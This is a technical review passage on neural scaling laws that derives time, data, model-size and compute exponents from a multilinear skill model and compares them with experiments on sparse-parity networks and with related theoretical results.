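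The connection is even less certain for language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, notes that attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, may specialise through a related process, but that researchers have not fully established the link in realistic models. It also describes a controlled experiment in which many heads gradually developed the same behaviour and their contributions added up to a sharp change in the whole network. A sudden improvement in such a network therefore does not by itself show that a single component followed a steep S-curve.

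## What scaling laws follow for training time, data, model size and compute?

In the multilinear model, a logistic curve gives the loss on each skill at any moment. Nam and colleagues derive all their scaling laws from the sum of these losses, weighted by skill frequency. This sum includes partly learned skills, whereas the quanta argument counted only finished ones, so the laws do not depend on stage-like training.

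### One formula for three resources

Suppose the model has room for the N most frequent of n_s skills and trains for a time T on a fixed set of D examples, d_k of which show skill k. The gradient on skill k is then proportional to d_k/D, the skill's share of the training set. Inserting the logistic curve into the skill loss ½(S − R_k)² gives

L = (S²/2) · [p_1 F_1 + … + p_N F_N + p_(N+1) + … + p_(n_s)],

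F_k = 1 / (1 + e^(2ηST·d_k/D) / M_k)²,

where M_k = S/R_k(0) − 1, which is about a million for a skill that starts at a millionth of S. The number F_k is the fraction of skill k's loss that remains. It starts very close to 1 and falls to 0 as the model learns the skill.

In this formula, training time appears in the exponent, data acts through the counts d_k, and model size sets where the first group of terms ends. The weights p_k are the true frequencies even when the training set is small, because L measures performance on new examples. In the five-skill example with α = 0.6, a model with room for three skills still has the loss on skills 4 and 5, even with unlimited time and data. That loss is 11% of the starting value.

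To find the law for one resource, Nam and colleagues let the other two grow without limit.

### Training time

With unlimited data, d_k/D settles at p_k = k^(−(α+1))/Z. If all skills also start at the same strength, F_k depends on k and T only through the product k^(−(α+1))·T. For α = 0.6, skill 10 goes through exactly the same curve as skill 1, about 40 times more slowly. A change in T therefore affects F_k in the same way as a suitable change in k:

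dF_k/dT = −(k / ((α+1)T)) · dF_k/dk.

For a long list of skills, an integral over k is a good approximation to the sum. Differentiating it with respect to T and substituting this relation gives

dL/dT = −(S²/2) · 1/((α+1)TZ) · ∫ k^(−α) (dF_k/dk) dk.

Integration by parts moves the derivative from F_k to k^(−α). The integral that remains is α times the loss itself, plus a contribution from the two ends of the list:

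dL/dT = −[αL + (S²/2Z)(N^(−α)F_N − F_1)] / ((α+1)T).

F_1 belongs to the most common skill and vanishes exponentially fast. The other end term contains N^(−α), which vanishes for an endless list. What is left is dL/L = −(α/(α+1)) · dT/T, so training 1% longer lowers the loss by α/(α+1) percent, whatever T is. The solution is

L ∝ T^(−α/(α+1)).

The derivation requires no gap between one skill and the next, so the power law holds even where stage-like training breaks down.

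### Data

With unlimited time and room, the model finishes every skill that has at least one training example, since even a single example keeps pushing the product a_k b_k towards S. A skill without examples stays at its starting strength. The model can learn from one example because it already contains the correct parity function, so getting one string right means getting all of them right. The expected loss is therefore the frequency-weighted chance that the training set missed a skill:

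L = (S²/2) · [p_1(1 − p_1)^D + p_2(1 − p_2)^D + …].

Apart from the factor S²/2, this is Hutter's formula for a learner that needs to see each feature once. For large D, (1 − p_k)^D is close to e^(−p_k D), which depends only on k^(−(α+1))·D. The calculation for time then applies with D in place of T, which gives L ∝ D^(−α/(α+1)).

Nam and colleagues also derive the constant. For α = 0.6 and infinitely many skills, it is about 0.88, so after D examples the loss is 0.88·D^(−0.375) times its starting value. This is 6.6% of the starting value after a thousand examples and 0.5% after a million.

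### Model size

With unlimited time and data, the model learns the N most frequent skills, which is all it has room for. The remaining loss is the combined frequency of the skills past rank N, the same tail that gave the power law in the number of quanta, so L ∝ N^(−α). The constant is 1/(αZ), or 0.73 for α = 0.6, so a model with 100 skill functions keeps about 4.6% of the starting loss. Each skill function has two weights, so a model with N of them has 2N parameters.

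### The S-curve is not needed

The one-weight model has the same scaling exponents, and Nam and colleagues show that the same derivation works for it. The fraction of skill k's loss that remains is F_k = e^(−2ηp_kT). The time law holds because F_k again depends on k and T only through k^(−(α+1))·T, and F_1 again vanishes exponentially. The data law holds because one example of a skill is still enough to learn it, and the size law holds because the model contains the same functions.

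More generally, any learning curve gives the same time exponent if it falls fast enough at late times and every skill follows it at a speed proportional to the skill's frequency. A sigmoidal curve changes only the constant factor in the loss. For α = 0.6, S = 1 and a starting value of one millionth of S, the two-weight model's loss is about three times the one-weight model's at any late time, so the two curves are parallel on logarithmic axes.

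Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, obtain the same exponent in a different linear model, which predicts the next token from the current one alone using a table of weights trained on squared error. If the frequency of the token with rank k falls as k^(−a), with a above 1, the error above its minimum falls as t^(−(1−1/a)) after t steps of gradient descent. Setting a = α+1 turns this into t^(−α/(α+1)).

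They also analyse sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount in the direction that lowers the loss, and which researchers often use as a simple stand-in for Adam. With the same token frequencies and a step size tuned to the length of the run, the error falls roughly as the inverse square of the number of steps, whatever the value of α. However, the number of steps required grows with the square root of the vocabulary size. The exponent α/(α+1) therefore depends on using plain gradient descent as well as on the power-law token frequencies.

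Experiments with real networks also show that the optimiser matters. *Physics of Skill Learning* trained networks on multitask sparse parity with several settings of Adam, and the exponents for steps and parameters changed with the settings. With the best-performing settings, both exponents tended to lie between α/(α+1) and α, but no setting matched either value precisely across the range of α.

### Compute

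Nam and colleagues define compute as C = N × T, since each training step has to update every weight. They assume that data is unlimited and free. For a given C, a larger model gets less training, so the question is how best to divide compute between model size and training time.

When both resources are limited, the loss is roughly the sum of two parts, one that falls as T^(−α/(α+1)) and one that falls as N^(−α). If T is much too small, the model has room for skills that it never gets round to learning. If T is much too large, the model has finished all its skills and the extra steps achieve nothing. The best split keeps the two parts in a fixed proportion, which requires

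T ∝ N^(α+1).

This is also how the learning time of skill N grows with N. The best plan is thus to stop training when the model has just learned the rarest skill it has room for. (One line of the paper prints the relation with the exponent on T instead of N, but the results that follow it agree with the version here.)

Substituting T ∝ N^(α+1) into C = N × T gives C ∝ N^(α+2). The rest follows:

N ∝ C^(1/(α+2)), T ∝ C^((α+1)/(α+2)), L ∝ C^(−α/(α+2)).

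No other split achieves a better exponent. Up to a constant, the loss is at least the larger of N^(−α) and T^(−α/(α+1)), and the larger of two numbers is at least any weighted geometric mean of them. With weights 1/(α+2) and (α+1)/(α+2), that mean is (NT)^(−α/(α+2)).

For α = 0.6, ten times the compute should go to a model 2.4 times as large, trained for 4.1 times as long, which lowers the loss to 59% of its previous value. Using all the extra compute to train longer would soon stop helping, because the model's size limits how low the loss can go.

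The definition of compute comes from *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024), which solves a linear model that learns from random combinations of features. The strength of the features and their contribution to the answer both fall as power laws. With both exponents set to α+1, which matches the parity data, the formulas give exponents of α/(α+1) for time and α for model size, as here. The best split of compute also increases training time faster than model size.

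Their data exponent, though, is α instead of α/(α+1). Each example in their model carries information about all the features, so D examples are enough to learn roughly the D strongest ones. Each parity example involves only one skill, so the number of skills covered by D examples grows as D^(1/(α+1)). The data law therefore depends on the assumption that each example uses a single skill, which makes it less secure than the laws for time and size.

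The parity model gives an exponent for N below one half for any positive α. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fitted exponents of 0.52 for model size and 0.48 for dataset size to a set of training runs, which is close to an even split.

### When each law holds

"Unlimited" here means large compared with something else. Nam and colleagues prove how large each resource must be for its effect on the loss to become negligible. In the table, T stands for the unitless product ηST, ≫ means "grows much faster than", and ε is any small positive number.

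| Scarce resource | Exponent of the loss | For α = 0.6 | Loss after a tenfold increase | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time T | −α/(α+1) | −0.375 | 42% | N^(α+1) ≫ T; D ≫ T³ and D ≫ NT² |
| Data D | −α/(α+1) | −0.375 | 42% | N^(α+1) ≫ D; T ≫ D(log D)^(1+ε) |
| Model size N | −α | −0.6 | 25% | T ≫ N^(α+1) with D ≫ T³, or D ≫ N^(α+1) with T ≫ D(log D)^(1+ε) |
| Compute C | −α/(α+2) | −0.23 | 59% | T proportional to N^(α+1); D ≫ T³ |

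The conditions on N come from comparing the rarest skill the model has room for with the rarest skill it can learn from the available time or data. In training time T, the model can learn skills up to a rank proportional to T^(1/(α+1)). Time is the limit if N is well above that rank, and size is the limit if N is well below it. The condition T ≫ D(log D)^(1+ε) comes from skills that appear only once in the training set. Each makes up 1/D of the set, so learning it takes a time of order D, with a logarithmic factor as a margin.

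The requirement D ≫ T³ is probably much stricter than necessary. It ensures that d_k/D is close enough to p_k, and the proof uses general bounds on the error from replacing one with the other. Suppose ηST = 1,000 and each skill starts at a millionth of S. The skill that is half learned at that moment has a frequency of about 0.7%, so 15,000 examples would include about 100 of it, and its share of the data would be within about 10% of its true frequency. The theorem requires far more than a billion examples. When D is larger than T but smaller than T³, none of the theorems applies, although nothing suggests that the loss behaves strangely in that range.

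The derivation for time assumed that every skill starts at the same strength. Nam and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds of the form T^(−α/(α+1)) that only require the starting strengths to lie between some fixed positive minimum and half of S, so the exponent does not depend on fine-tuned starting values.

Nam and colleagues can calculate the exact constant in the scaling law for time when all starting strengths are equal. When the starting strength r is small, the constant grows as (log(S/r))^(α/(α+1)). With α = 0.6, lowering r from a millionth of S to a billionth raises the later loss by only about a sixth. The constant for compute also depends on the ratio between T and N^(α+1). They found no formula for the best ratio and searched for the minimum numerically.

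Except at small α, the power laws agree well with curves computed from the joint formula, using 100,000 skills and a starting strength of 1% of S. This comparison tests the approximations in the derivation, such as replacing a sum with an integral. It involved no trained networks, so it is not evidence about how they behave.

### Why the laws bend when α is small

At small α, the cause of the disagreement is the end term that the derivation dropped because N^(−α) vanishes for an endless list. With α = 0.1 and a list of N = 50,000 skills, N^(−α) is 0.34, which is far from zero. Keeping the term changes the equation for time to

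dL/dT = −(α/(α+1)) · (L + L_C)/T, with L_C = S²N^(−α)/(2αZ),

where Z now adds up only the N skills on the list. The solution is a power law minus a constant: L + L_C, rather than L, falls as T^(−α/(α+1)).

The constant L_C is the loss that skills past rank N would contribute if the list continued. The power law describes an infinite list, so a finite list's loss is lower by L_C until training gets close to the last skills. On logarithmic axes the curve bends downwards, and the magnitude of its slope at any point is α/(α+1) multiplied by 1 + L_C/L.

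In the example, L_C is about 47% of the starting loss. With an endless list of skills, the predicted slope is 0.09 throughout, but the corrected slope is 0.18 when the loss has halved and 0.26 when it has fallen to a quarter, although the model has by then learned only about 700 of the 50,000 skills. Nam and colleagues show that the corrected formula follows the computed loss much more closely. The same effect makes the loss fall faster than the predicted power law in their compute experiment at α = 0.3. With α = 0.6 and the same 50,000 skills, L_C is about 0.1% of the starting loss and has little effect.

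Increasing the number of skills N reduces N^(−α) very slowly when α is small. Bringing it down to 1% takes 2,200 skills at α = 0.6, but 10^20 at α = 0.1. Language models have small measured exponents. If their α is also small, their loss curves could be steeper than α/(α+1) over the whole measurable range, and estimating α from the slope would give too high a value.

At α = 0 the power law disappears. The frequencies are then proportional to 1/k, as in Zipf's original law, and their sum grows without limit as the list gets longer, so the length of the list always matters. Kunstner and Bach analyze this case for their next-token model with a vocabulary of d tokens. The error falls in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, and reaching a fraction ε of the starting error takes about ½·d^(1−ε) steps. Reaching a tenth of the starting error therefore takes about 2,000 steps with 10,000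 tokens and 126,000 steps with a million. On a real text collection with 32,000 tokens, gradient descent came close to their prediction.

The correction for a finite list could also account for most of the discrepancy between the uncorrected formula and the parity networks of Michaud and colleagues. For α = 0.4, the networks' loss fell with training steps at an exponent of about 0.45, while the formula gives 0.29. The dataset had 500 tasks, which makes L_C about 7% of the starting loss. The corrected slope is then 0.39 when the loss is down to a fifth of its starting value and 0.49 when it is down to a tenth. This calculation is rough, because the correction assumes gradient flow and learning times proportional to 1/p_k, and neither held for these networks.

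## How well do the formulas predict when a trained network learns each skill?

Predicting when a trained network learns a particular skill is a harder test than predicting the total loss, as the scaling laws do, because the total can be roughly right even if the losses predicted for individual skills are wrong.

The basic multilinear model does not accurately predict when a trained network learns each skill, because the model's parity functions are built in. A network has to find three hidden positions among 32 task bits and build the parity from hidden units that start with random weights. To allow for this, Nam and colleagues add one constant for each resource (training time, data and network width). They fit each constant to a network that learns a single skill, then use the same value to make predictions for a network that learns five.

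### The networks

The experiments use a ReLU network with two layers of weights and, except in the width experiment, 1,000 hidden units. There are five skills with α = 0.6, each with three hidden positions, and no two skills share a position. The target scale S is 5. Nam and colleagues use plain stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.05. For the time experiment, they train for 30,000 steps on fresh batches of 4,000 examples and measure each skill's strength every 50 steps, using 20,000 new examples per skill. For the data and width experiments, they train for 500,000 steps and measure at the end. They run the time and data experiments ten times each and the width experiment 50 times.

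The width experiment uses Adam, because very narrow networks tend to get stuck at nearly flat saddle points under plain gradient descent. The paper gives the spread of the starting weights as 0.001 in one place and 0.01 in another. The emergent times depend on this spread, so anyone repeating the time experiment would need to know which value is right.

### One constant for each resource

For time, the constant is a factor B² that multiplies the growth rate in the logistic formula, making the exponent −2ηB²p_kST. The fitted B² is 1/22, so the network learns a skill about 22 times more slowly than a model that already has the parity function. This factor slows every skill equally, so it cancels out of the ratio between two learning times. The experiment with the five-skill network mainly tests this ratio, which depends only on the skills' frequencies if their starting strengths are equal.

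To model the effect of the amount of data, Nam and colleagues split each skill function g_k into D_c uncorrelated component functions. The model must find D_c weights to learn the skill, and each example of the skill supplies one equation for them. It recovers g_k exactly from D_c or more examples and learns the skill partially from fewer. The fitted value of D_c is 800.

The width constant, N_c, works similarly. Each skill consists of N_c component functions, and a model with room for N components adds them in order of skill frequency. When N is the number of hidden units, the best fit is N_c = 4. This is plausible because the paper also gives a hand-built network that computes three-bit parity with three hidden units.

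Only the time prediction depends on the S-shaped learning curve. According to Nam and colleagues, the one-weight model gives the same predictions for data and width when extended in the same way. A good match on data and width therefore supports the idea that skills are separate and learned in order of frequency, but it is not evidence for the product of two weights.

### What the constants predict for five skills

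The predictions can be calculated by hand. Skill 1 makes up 59.3% of the data, so a training set needs 800/0.593, or about 1,350 examples, to contain 800 of that skill. Skill 5 makes up 4.5%, so the set needs about 17,700 examples to contain the same number. The times below come from the saturation-time formula with a 5% cut-off and the growth rate divided by 22.

| Skill | Share of the data | Steps from 5% to 95% | Examples for full strength | Hidden units for full strength |
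|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.3% | 440 | 1,350 | 4 |
| 2 | 19.6% | 1,330 | 4,090 | 8 |
| 3 | 10.2% | 2,540 | 7,830 | 12 |
| 4 | 6.4% | 4,020 | 12,400 | 16 |
| 5 | 4.5% | 5,740 | 17,700 | 20 |

The width column grows by four units per skill, while the times and the numbers of examples grow as k^1.6.

Nam and colleagues plot the network's five skill strengths against each resource and overlay the model's curves. For all three resources, the skills appear in order of frequency and the model's curves rise at roughly the right places. This is a real success because the model has only one fitted number per resource, and the fit used no information about skills 2 to 5.

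The test conditions also favour the model. Neighbouring skills differ in frequency by at least 43%, which makes their order easy to predict, and their hidden positions do not overlap. All five parities are equally hard, so one constant works for all of them. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) names the independence of the subtasks as one of the main limitations of multitask sparse parity. The constants 22, 800 and 4 were also measured in one setup, and the model gives no way to calculate them for parities with more hidden positions or longer strings. A forecast for a language model would need a comparable skill to calibrate on.

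### Skills finish later than predicted

In the time experiment, the network's skills emerge at about the predicted moments but take longer to reach full strength. Nam and colleagues attribute this to the several hidden units needed for each parity. The skill strength is the sum of the units' contributions, each of which follows its own S-shaped curve, some slower than others. The sum therefore starts to rise when the fast units do, but keeps rising gradually until the slow ones finish.

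The three-unit network illustrates this, with its weights tied so that only four free parameters remain. Two units saturate on a similar schedule, and the third takes about twice as long. A logistic curve has a single rate, so no choice of B² can match both the early rise and the tail.

The formula thus predicts the emergent time more reliably than the time at which the skill is nearly complete. Its estimate of when a network performs a task dependably is too early.

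### Skills appear more abruptly with data

When the training set contains far fewer than 800 examples of a skill, the model predicts partial learning, but the networks learn less than predicted and then improve more abruptly as the dataset grows. Nam and colleagues suggest that this happens because a network does not keep its skills fully separate. The few examples of a rare skill may act like noise in the data for the common skills, and the network can fit those examples without learning the rule behind them.

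The formula for partial learning seems to contain an error as well. For d_k examples, with d_k below D_c, the paper gives

R_k/S = 1 − √(1 − d_k/D_c).

The result should instead be R_k/S = d_k/D_c, on average over training sets. Treat the D_c weights of skill k as a vector. The correct vector w* has D_c equal entries of S/√D_c, so its length is S. Gradient descent can change the weights only in directions spanned by the training examples, and d_k examples span d_k of the D_c dimensions. If the weights start near zero, training ends at w, the projection of w* onto that span.

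The skill strength R_k is the average of the output times g_k, which equals w·w*/S. Because w is a projection of w*, w·w* equals the squared length of w. The squared length of w* is S², and d_k random directions out of D_c capture a share d_k/D_c of it on average. Dividing by S gives R_k = S·d_k/D_c.

The paper's loss for a partly learned skill, ½S²(1 − d_k/D_c), agrees with this calculation. The discrepancy arises when Nam and colleagues convert the loss into a strength with the relation L_k = ½(S − R_k)², which holds only if the output on skill k is a multiple of g_k. A partly trained model's output also contains a part unrelated to g_k, which adds to the loss without changing the strength. For width, they calculate the strength directly and get the linear result, in which a skill with r of its N_c components has strength S·r/N_c.

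| Examples of the skill | Published formula | Direct calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 5% | 10% |
| 400 | 29% | 50% |
| 600 | 50% | 75% |
| 800 | 100% | 100% |

Both formulas predict complete learning at 800 examples, so the correction doesn't change the sample sizes needed as long as D_c stays the same. But the value of 800 came from fitting the published curve, and a refit with the straight line could give a different number. The correction also makes the agreement with the networks worse. The networks already learned less from a few examples than the published formula predicts, and the direct calculation predicts about twice as much learning there as that formula does. The all-or-nothing threshold of τ examples that Michaud and colleagues assumed may describe this part of the curve better.

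The basic model also cannot reproduce grokking, in which a network fits its training examples long before it does well on new ones. In the model, the same skill strength determines the loss on both.

### Narrow networks sometimes learn the wrong skill

The width experiment gives the noisiest results. At width 10, the model assigns four components each to skills 1 and 2 and has two left for skill 3. It therefore predicts strengths of 1, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. Nam and colleagues list the strengths that ten trained networks of this width reached:

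| Skill | Model | Eight typical runs | Run 2 | Run 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.95–0.96 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.52–0.92 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.78 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The range for skill 2 in the typical runs leaves out one entry, which the paper prints as 4.5. That value is either a misprint or a strength that has not been divided by S = 5, in which case it should be 0.90.

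In eight of the ten runs, the network learned the first two skills, part of the third and nothing of the other two, as the model predicts. The third skill was stronger than predicted in all eight, averaging 0.71. One possible reason is that four units per skill is a slight overestimate. If the first two skills took three units each, the third would have four left.

The other two runs broke the frequency order. Run 2 skipped skill 3 and learned most of skill 4, which is about a third less common. Run 7 almost entirely missed skill 2, although that skill is nearly twice as common as skill 3, which the network learned well. Nam and colleagues speculate that the random starting weights sometimes favour a rarer skill. Once that skill occupies a narrow network's few units, there may be none left for the more common one.

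Despite these exceptions, the average over many runs still follows the model's ordering. But predicting that a given network of width 10 has skill 2 would have been wrong in one run out of ten.

### A transformer

To test whether the results extend to another architecture, Nam and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on five parity skills with α = 0.9. The transformer had one block with four attention heads. They used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which adds a share of the previous steps to each new one. They measured emergent times with a 5% cut-off and averaged them over five runs.

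The emergence times followed k^(α+1), here k^1.9, so skill 5 should take about 21 times as long as skill 1 to emerge. The strengths also rose along S-shaped curves. The experiment tested only how learning time depends on frequency. It did not repeat the fitting of constants or test how a transformer's skills depend on data or width. Five skills are few for establishing a power law, although a much weaker dependence would have been visible. If learning time grew as p_k^(−0.81), as Michaud and colleagues measured, skill 5 would take only about 12 times as long as skill 1.

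### Other networks and optimisers

The choice of optimiser probably explains much of the difference between those two results, since the transformer experiment did not use Adam. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, a two-layer network trained with Adam learned two parity tasks, one ten times rarer than the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, rather than ten times. In a simplified model of the same situation, the rarer task's learning time grew roughly as 1/p_k under plain gradient descent and more slowly under Adam.

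This makes the time formula less useful for forecasting, since developers usually train language models with Adam or one of its variants. The predicted order of learning may still hold, but the formula would overestimate how long the rare skills take to learn.

No direct replication of the three calibrations seems to have been published, but later experiments provide some related evidence. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, trained a network on 64 parity tasks with two hidden bits each. The loss on each task fell sharply at its own time, and the fall in the average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the typical fall on a single task. More frequent tasks were learned earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time, where −1 would mean a perfect ordering. Frequency therefore explains most of the order,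 but some swaps are expected in a long list, because neighbouring tasks can have almost the same frequency.

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) tested the predictions for width by training networks with 8 to 128 hidden units on tasks whose frequencies fell as a power of rank, with exponents of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. For all four exponents, the set of learned tasks followed the theoretical thresholds for the width at which each task should appear, and the networks again learned tasks in order of frequency.

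With the two steepest exponents, however, the wider networks used some of their extra units to improve on the most common tasks, which delayed learning of the rarer ones. The assumption that each skill takes exactly four units can't account for this, because it implies that extra units don't improve a learned skill. It may suit three-bit parities, which a few units can represent exactly, better than tasks that a network can keep refining.

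## What can be proved when the network must discover the skills itself?

The multilinear model starts with the correct parity functions, and Nam and colleagues use a fitted slowing factor to account for the time needed to find them. Other theorists have analysed networks that must find the functions themselves, and have proved what makes the search slow and when a network can run many searches at once without interference between them.

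### Why parity is hard for gradient descent

In principle, sparse parity can be solved with very little data. With 32 task bits and three hidden positions, there are 4,960 possible sets of positions. Each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets, so 20 examples almost always leave only the right one. If all the labels are correct, a computer can find the positions by solving a system of linear equations, without checking the sets one by one.

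Gradient descent works with averages over examples, and for parity these averages give almost no information about which positions matter. Suppose the hidden positions are 1, 4 and 6. A network that computes the parity of bits 1, 4 and 7 has two positions right, but it is correct on exactly half of all strings, the same as a network that computes the parity of three irrelevant bits.

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) starts from the known result that a learner given only noisy averages needs about n_b^m such averages to find m hidden positions among n_b bits. Noisy gradient descent has a similar limit, whatever the network's architecture. For three hidden positions, n_b^m is about 33,000 with 32 bits and eight times as large with 64. A slowing factor fitted at one string length therefore probably does not carry over to another.

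Barak and colleagues then trained fifteen kinds of network on tasks with two to four hidden positions among 10, 20 or 30 bits. With a suitable learning rate, every kind solved every task within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the trials. The number of steps grew roughly as n_b to a power proportional to m, so ordinary training came fairly close to the theoretical limit, though the exponent got worse on longer strings. Most networks showed a long plateau followed by a sudden drop in error. Networks with 100 or more polynomial units improved steadily from the start, so a plateau is not inevitable even on parity.

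### Progress during the plateau

Several of the experiments suggest that training does more than let random batches push the weights around until they hit the solution. None of a million runs succeeded near the start, whereas a random search sometimes would. Runs with the same starting weights but different examples took similar times to learn. Beyond a certain width, extra units did not speed up learning, although they would help a random search.

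The gradient contains a weak signal about the hidden positions. In a small example, the input has 31 bits, each written as +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the hidden bits, which are at positions 1 and 4. One ReLU unit has all its weights equal to 1, so it is active when most bits are +1. The gradient on the weight of bit i depends on the average of the answer times bit i over the strings that activate the unit.

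For bit 1, this product is just bit 4, because bit 1 times itself is 1, and a single bit agrees with the majority fairly often. For an irrelevant bit such as bit 9, it is the product of bits 1, 4 and 9, which has a much weaker correlation with the majority. The gradient on each hidden position is 29 times as large as on any other position, according to the formulas for these correlations. A batch large enough to average out the noise would reveal both hidden positions in the first step.

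Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap. It shrinks as n_b^(−(m−1)/2), so the number of examples needed to detect it grows roughly as n_b^(m−1). They use the gap to prove that gradient descent trains a two-layer ReLU network to solve sparse parity, but only for even m. With three hidden positions and an odd number of bits, the majority is uncorrelated with both the relevant and the irrelevant products, so there is no gap. The proof therefore does not cover the three-bit parities in the multitask experiments, although trained networks do learn them. The theorem also requires a batch of more than n_b^m examples. At that size a single step reveals the positions, so the proof explains why training succeeds but not why there is a plateau.

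The analysis of the plateau uses a simpler network, which splits the bits into m blocks with one hidden position in each, computes a weighted sum of each block, and multiplies the sums. The weight on each hidden position grows at a rate equal to the product of the weights on the other hidden positions. With m = 3 and all weights starting at 1, these weights share a value w that obeys dw/dt = w², so w = 1/(1 − t). This value is 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99.

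Meanwhile the irrelevant weights stay at 1 and add noise of size about √(n_b/3) to each block, so the error hardly changes until w is of similar size. Barak and colleagues prove that when m is at least 3, the fraction of training time this network spends above 49% error approaches 1 as the strings get longer.

They also looked for progress that the loss does not show. In one trained network, the largest change in any weight since the start of training grew gradually throughout the plateau, and the pattern differed from that of a network trained on noise.

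### A target made of many neurons

These proofs concern one skill at a time. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, prove a scaling law for a network that must discover many. The correct output is itself a two-layer network:

y = λ_1 σ(v_1·x) + λ_2 σ(v_2·x) + … + λ_P σ(v_P·x).

The input x consists of d independent Gaussian numbers. The P directions v_k in the input space are perpendicular to each other. The function σ, the same for every neuron, turns the component of x along v_k into a response. The weights λ_k fall with rank as k^(−γ), where Ren and colleagues write β for γ. Each target neuron corresponds to a skill, and the learner does not know the directions.

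The learner is a second two-layer network with N neurons, all starting from tiny random weights. Both layers train together by online stochastic gradient descent, which uses one new example per step, so the number of steps equals the number of samples.

How hard a direction is to find depends on the information exponent of σ. The Hermite polynomials z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z, z⁴ − 6z² + 3 and so on are uncorrelated with each other when z is Gaussian, and σ is a weighted sum of them plus a constant. The information exponent q is the lowest degree with a nonzero weight in this sum. When q = 1, a straight line correlates with the neuron's response and gives the learner a strong hint about the direction, whereas when q = 4, no line, parabola or cubic correlates with the response. The exponent plays much the same role as the number of hidden positions in parity.

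Let u be the overlap between a learner neuron's direction and the correct one, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for identical. In d dimensions, a random direction has a u² of about 1/d. For q = 4 and small u, Ren and colleagues start from the known equation

d(u²)/dt ≈ 8λ_k (u²)²,

which has the same form as the equation for w. With d = 2,048 and a starting u² of 1/2,048, u² is 0.1% halfway through the wait, 0.5% after 90% of it and 5% after 99%. A logistic skill that starts at a millionth of its final strength is already at 20% after 90% of the time it takes to reach half strength. These neurons therefore appear much more abruptly than skills in the multilinear model.

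The theorem gives the time at which the learner finds target neuron k. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, it is

t_k ∝ k^γ · d^(q/2−1) / η,

where η is the learning rate. Before a moment just short of t_k, the learner has made almost no progress on the neuron, and just after t_k it has both the direction and the weight nearly right. The width of this window, as a share of t_k, shrinks to zero as d grows.

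The learner finds the neurons only roughly in order of their weights. Finding a neuron takes a time proportional to 1/(λ_k u^(q−2)), with u measured at the start, so the learner can find a weaker neuron before a slightly stronger one if a learner neuron starts closer to the weaker one. Nam and colleagues suspected that the starting weights had a similar effect when some of their narrow networks skipped a common skill.

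### How the jumps add up

Each discovery removes a share of the loss proportional to λ_k², or k^(−2γ). After the learner has found the first k neurons, the remaining loss is the sum of j^(−2γ) over all j above k, which is about k^(1−2γ)/(2γ − 1) if γ is above ½. The time needed is proportional to k^γ, so k is proportional to t^(1/γ). Substituting gives

L ∝ t^(−(2γ−1)/γ).

Replacing the sum with an integral smooths out the jumps, as in the quanta argument. The difficult part of the proof is showing that the network discovers the targets at the times t_k when all the neurons train together. A network with N neurons finds about N targets, up to logarithmic factors, which leaves a loss proportional to N^(−(2γ−1)).

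The loss follows a second scaling law in the number of samples if the experimenter chooses the learning rate to suit the training budget. Finding weaker neurons requires a smaller learning rate, because otherwise the noise from single examples drowns out the signal. If the rate falls in proportion to λ_k, finding neuron k takes time proportional to k^(2γ) instead of k^γ, which halves the exponent relating loss to the number of samples. Ren and colleagues call this the unstable scaling law, because the learning rate is too high to find neurons weaker than k.

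These exponents compare easily with those of the parity model. Setting 2γ = α + 1 makes the skills contribute to the loss in the same proportions in both models, so γ = 0.8 corresponds to α = 0.6:

| Resource | Exponent in the neuron model | At γ = 0.8 | Parity model at α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width N | −(2γ−1) | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Steps, fixed learning rate | −(2γ−1)/γ | −0.75 | −0.375 |
| Samples, learning rate tuned to the budget | −(2γ−1)/(2γ) | −0.375 | −0.375 |
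| Compute (width × steps), fixed learning rate | −(2γ−1)/(γ+1) | −0.33 | −0.23 |

The width exponents agree because both learners keep the largest terms of the same sum. The exponent for steps is twice as large in the neuron model because a neuron's weight affects the loss quadratically but the learning speed linearly, while a parity skill's frequency affects both linearly. The sample exponents also agree, but through different mechanisms, since the parity model needs more data for rare skills and the neuron model needs more averaging for weak ones.

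The theorem's conditions are very strict. One is that d must exceed a quantity that grows as the eighth power of the ratio of N·P·max(N, P) to the allowed chance of failure. With five target neurons, five learner neurons, a one-in-ten chance of failure and all constants set to one, d would have to be more than 10^24. Ren and colleagues also simulated 1,024 target neurons in 2,048 dimensions, with γ = 0.8 and gradients free of sampling noise. The loss fell with compute at a slope close to the predicted −1/3, though slightly steeper because the list of neurons was finite. The law seems to hold far outside the proof's conditions, but the simulation doesn't test whether it holds for other kinds of data.

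### Quadratic neurons and other proofs

Ren and colleagues need an information exponent above 2 to keep the searches for different directions from interfering with each other. Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions*, solve the case q = 2, where each neuron responds with z² − 1. The plateau lasts only about log d in this case, and the learner's progress on one direction directly affects its progress on others. In their example with two directions, the learner's alignment with the weaker one does not rise steadily.

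If the starting weights treat each direction separately, the directions evolve independently and training can be solved exactly. Ben Arous and colleagues bracket the real starting point between two such starting points, one larger and one smaller, and prove that the real trajectory stays between the two exact ones. As d grows, the upper and lower trajectories merge, so the learner finds direction k at a time proportional to k^γ, as if the directions were independent. The exponents for width and for the number of steps at a fixed learning rate match those of Ren and colleagues.

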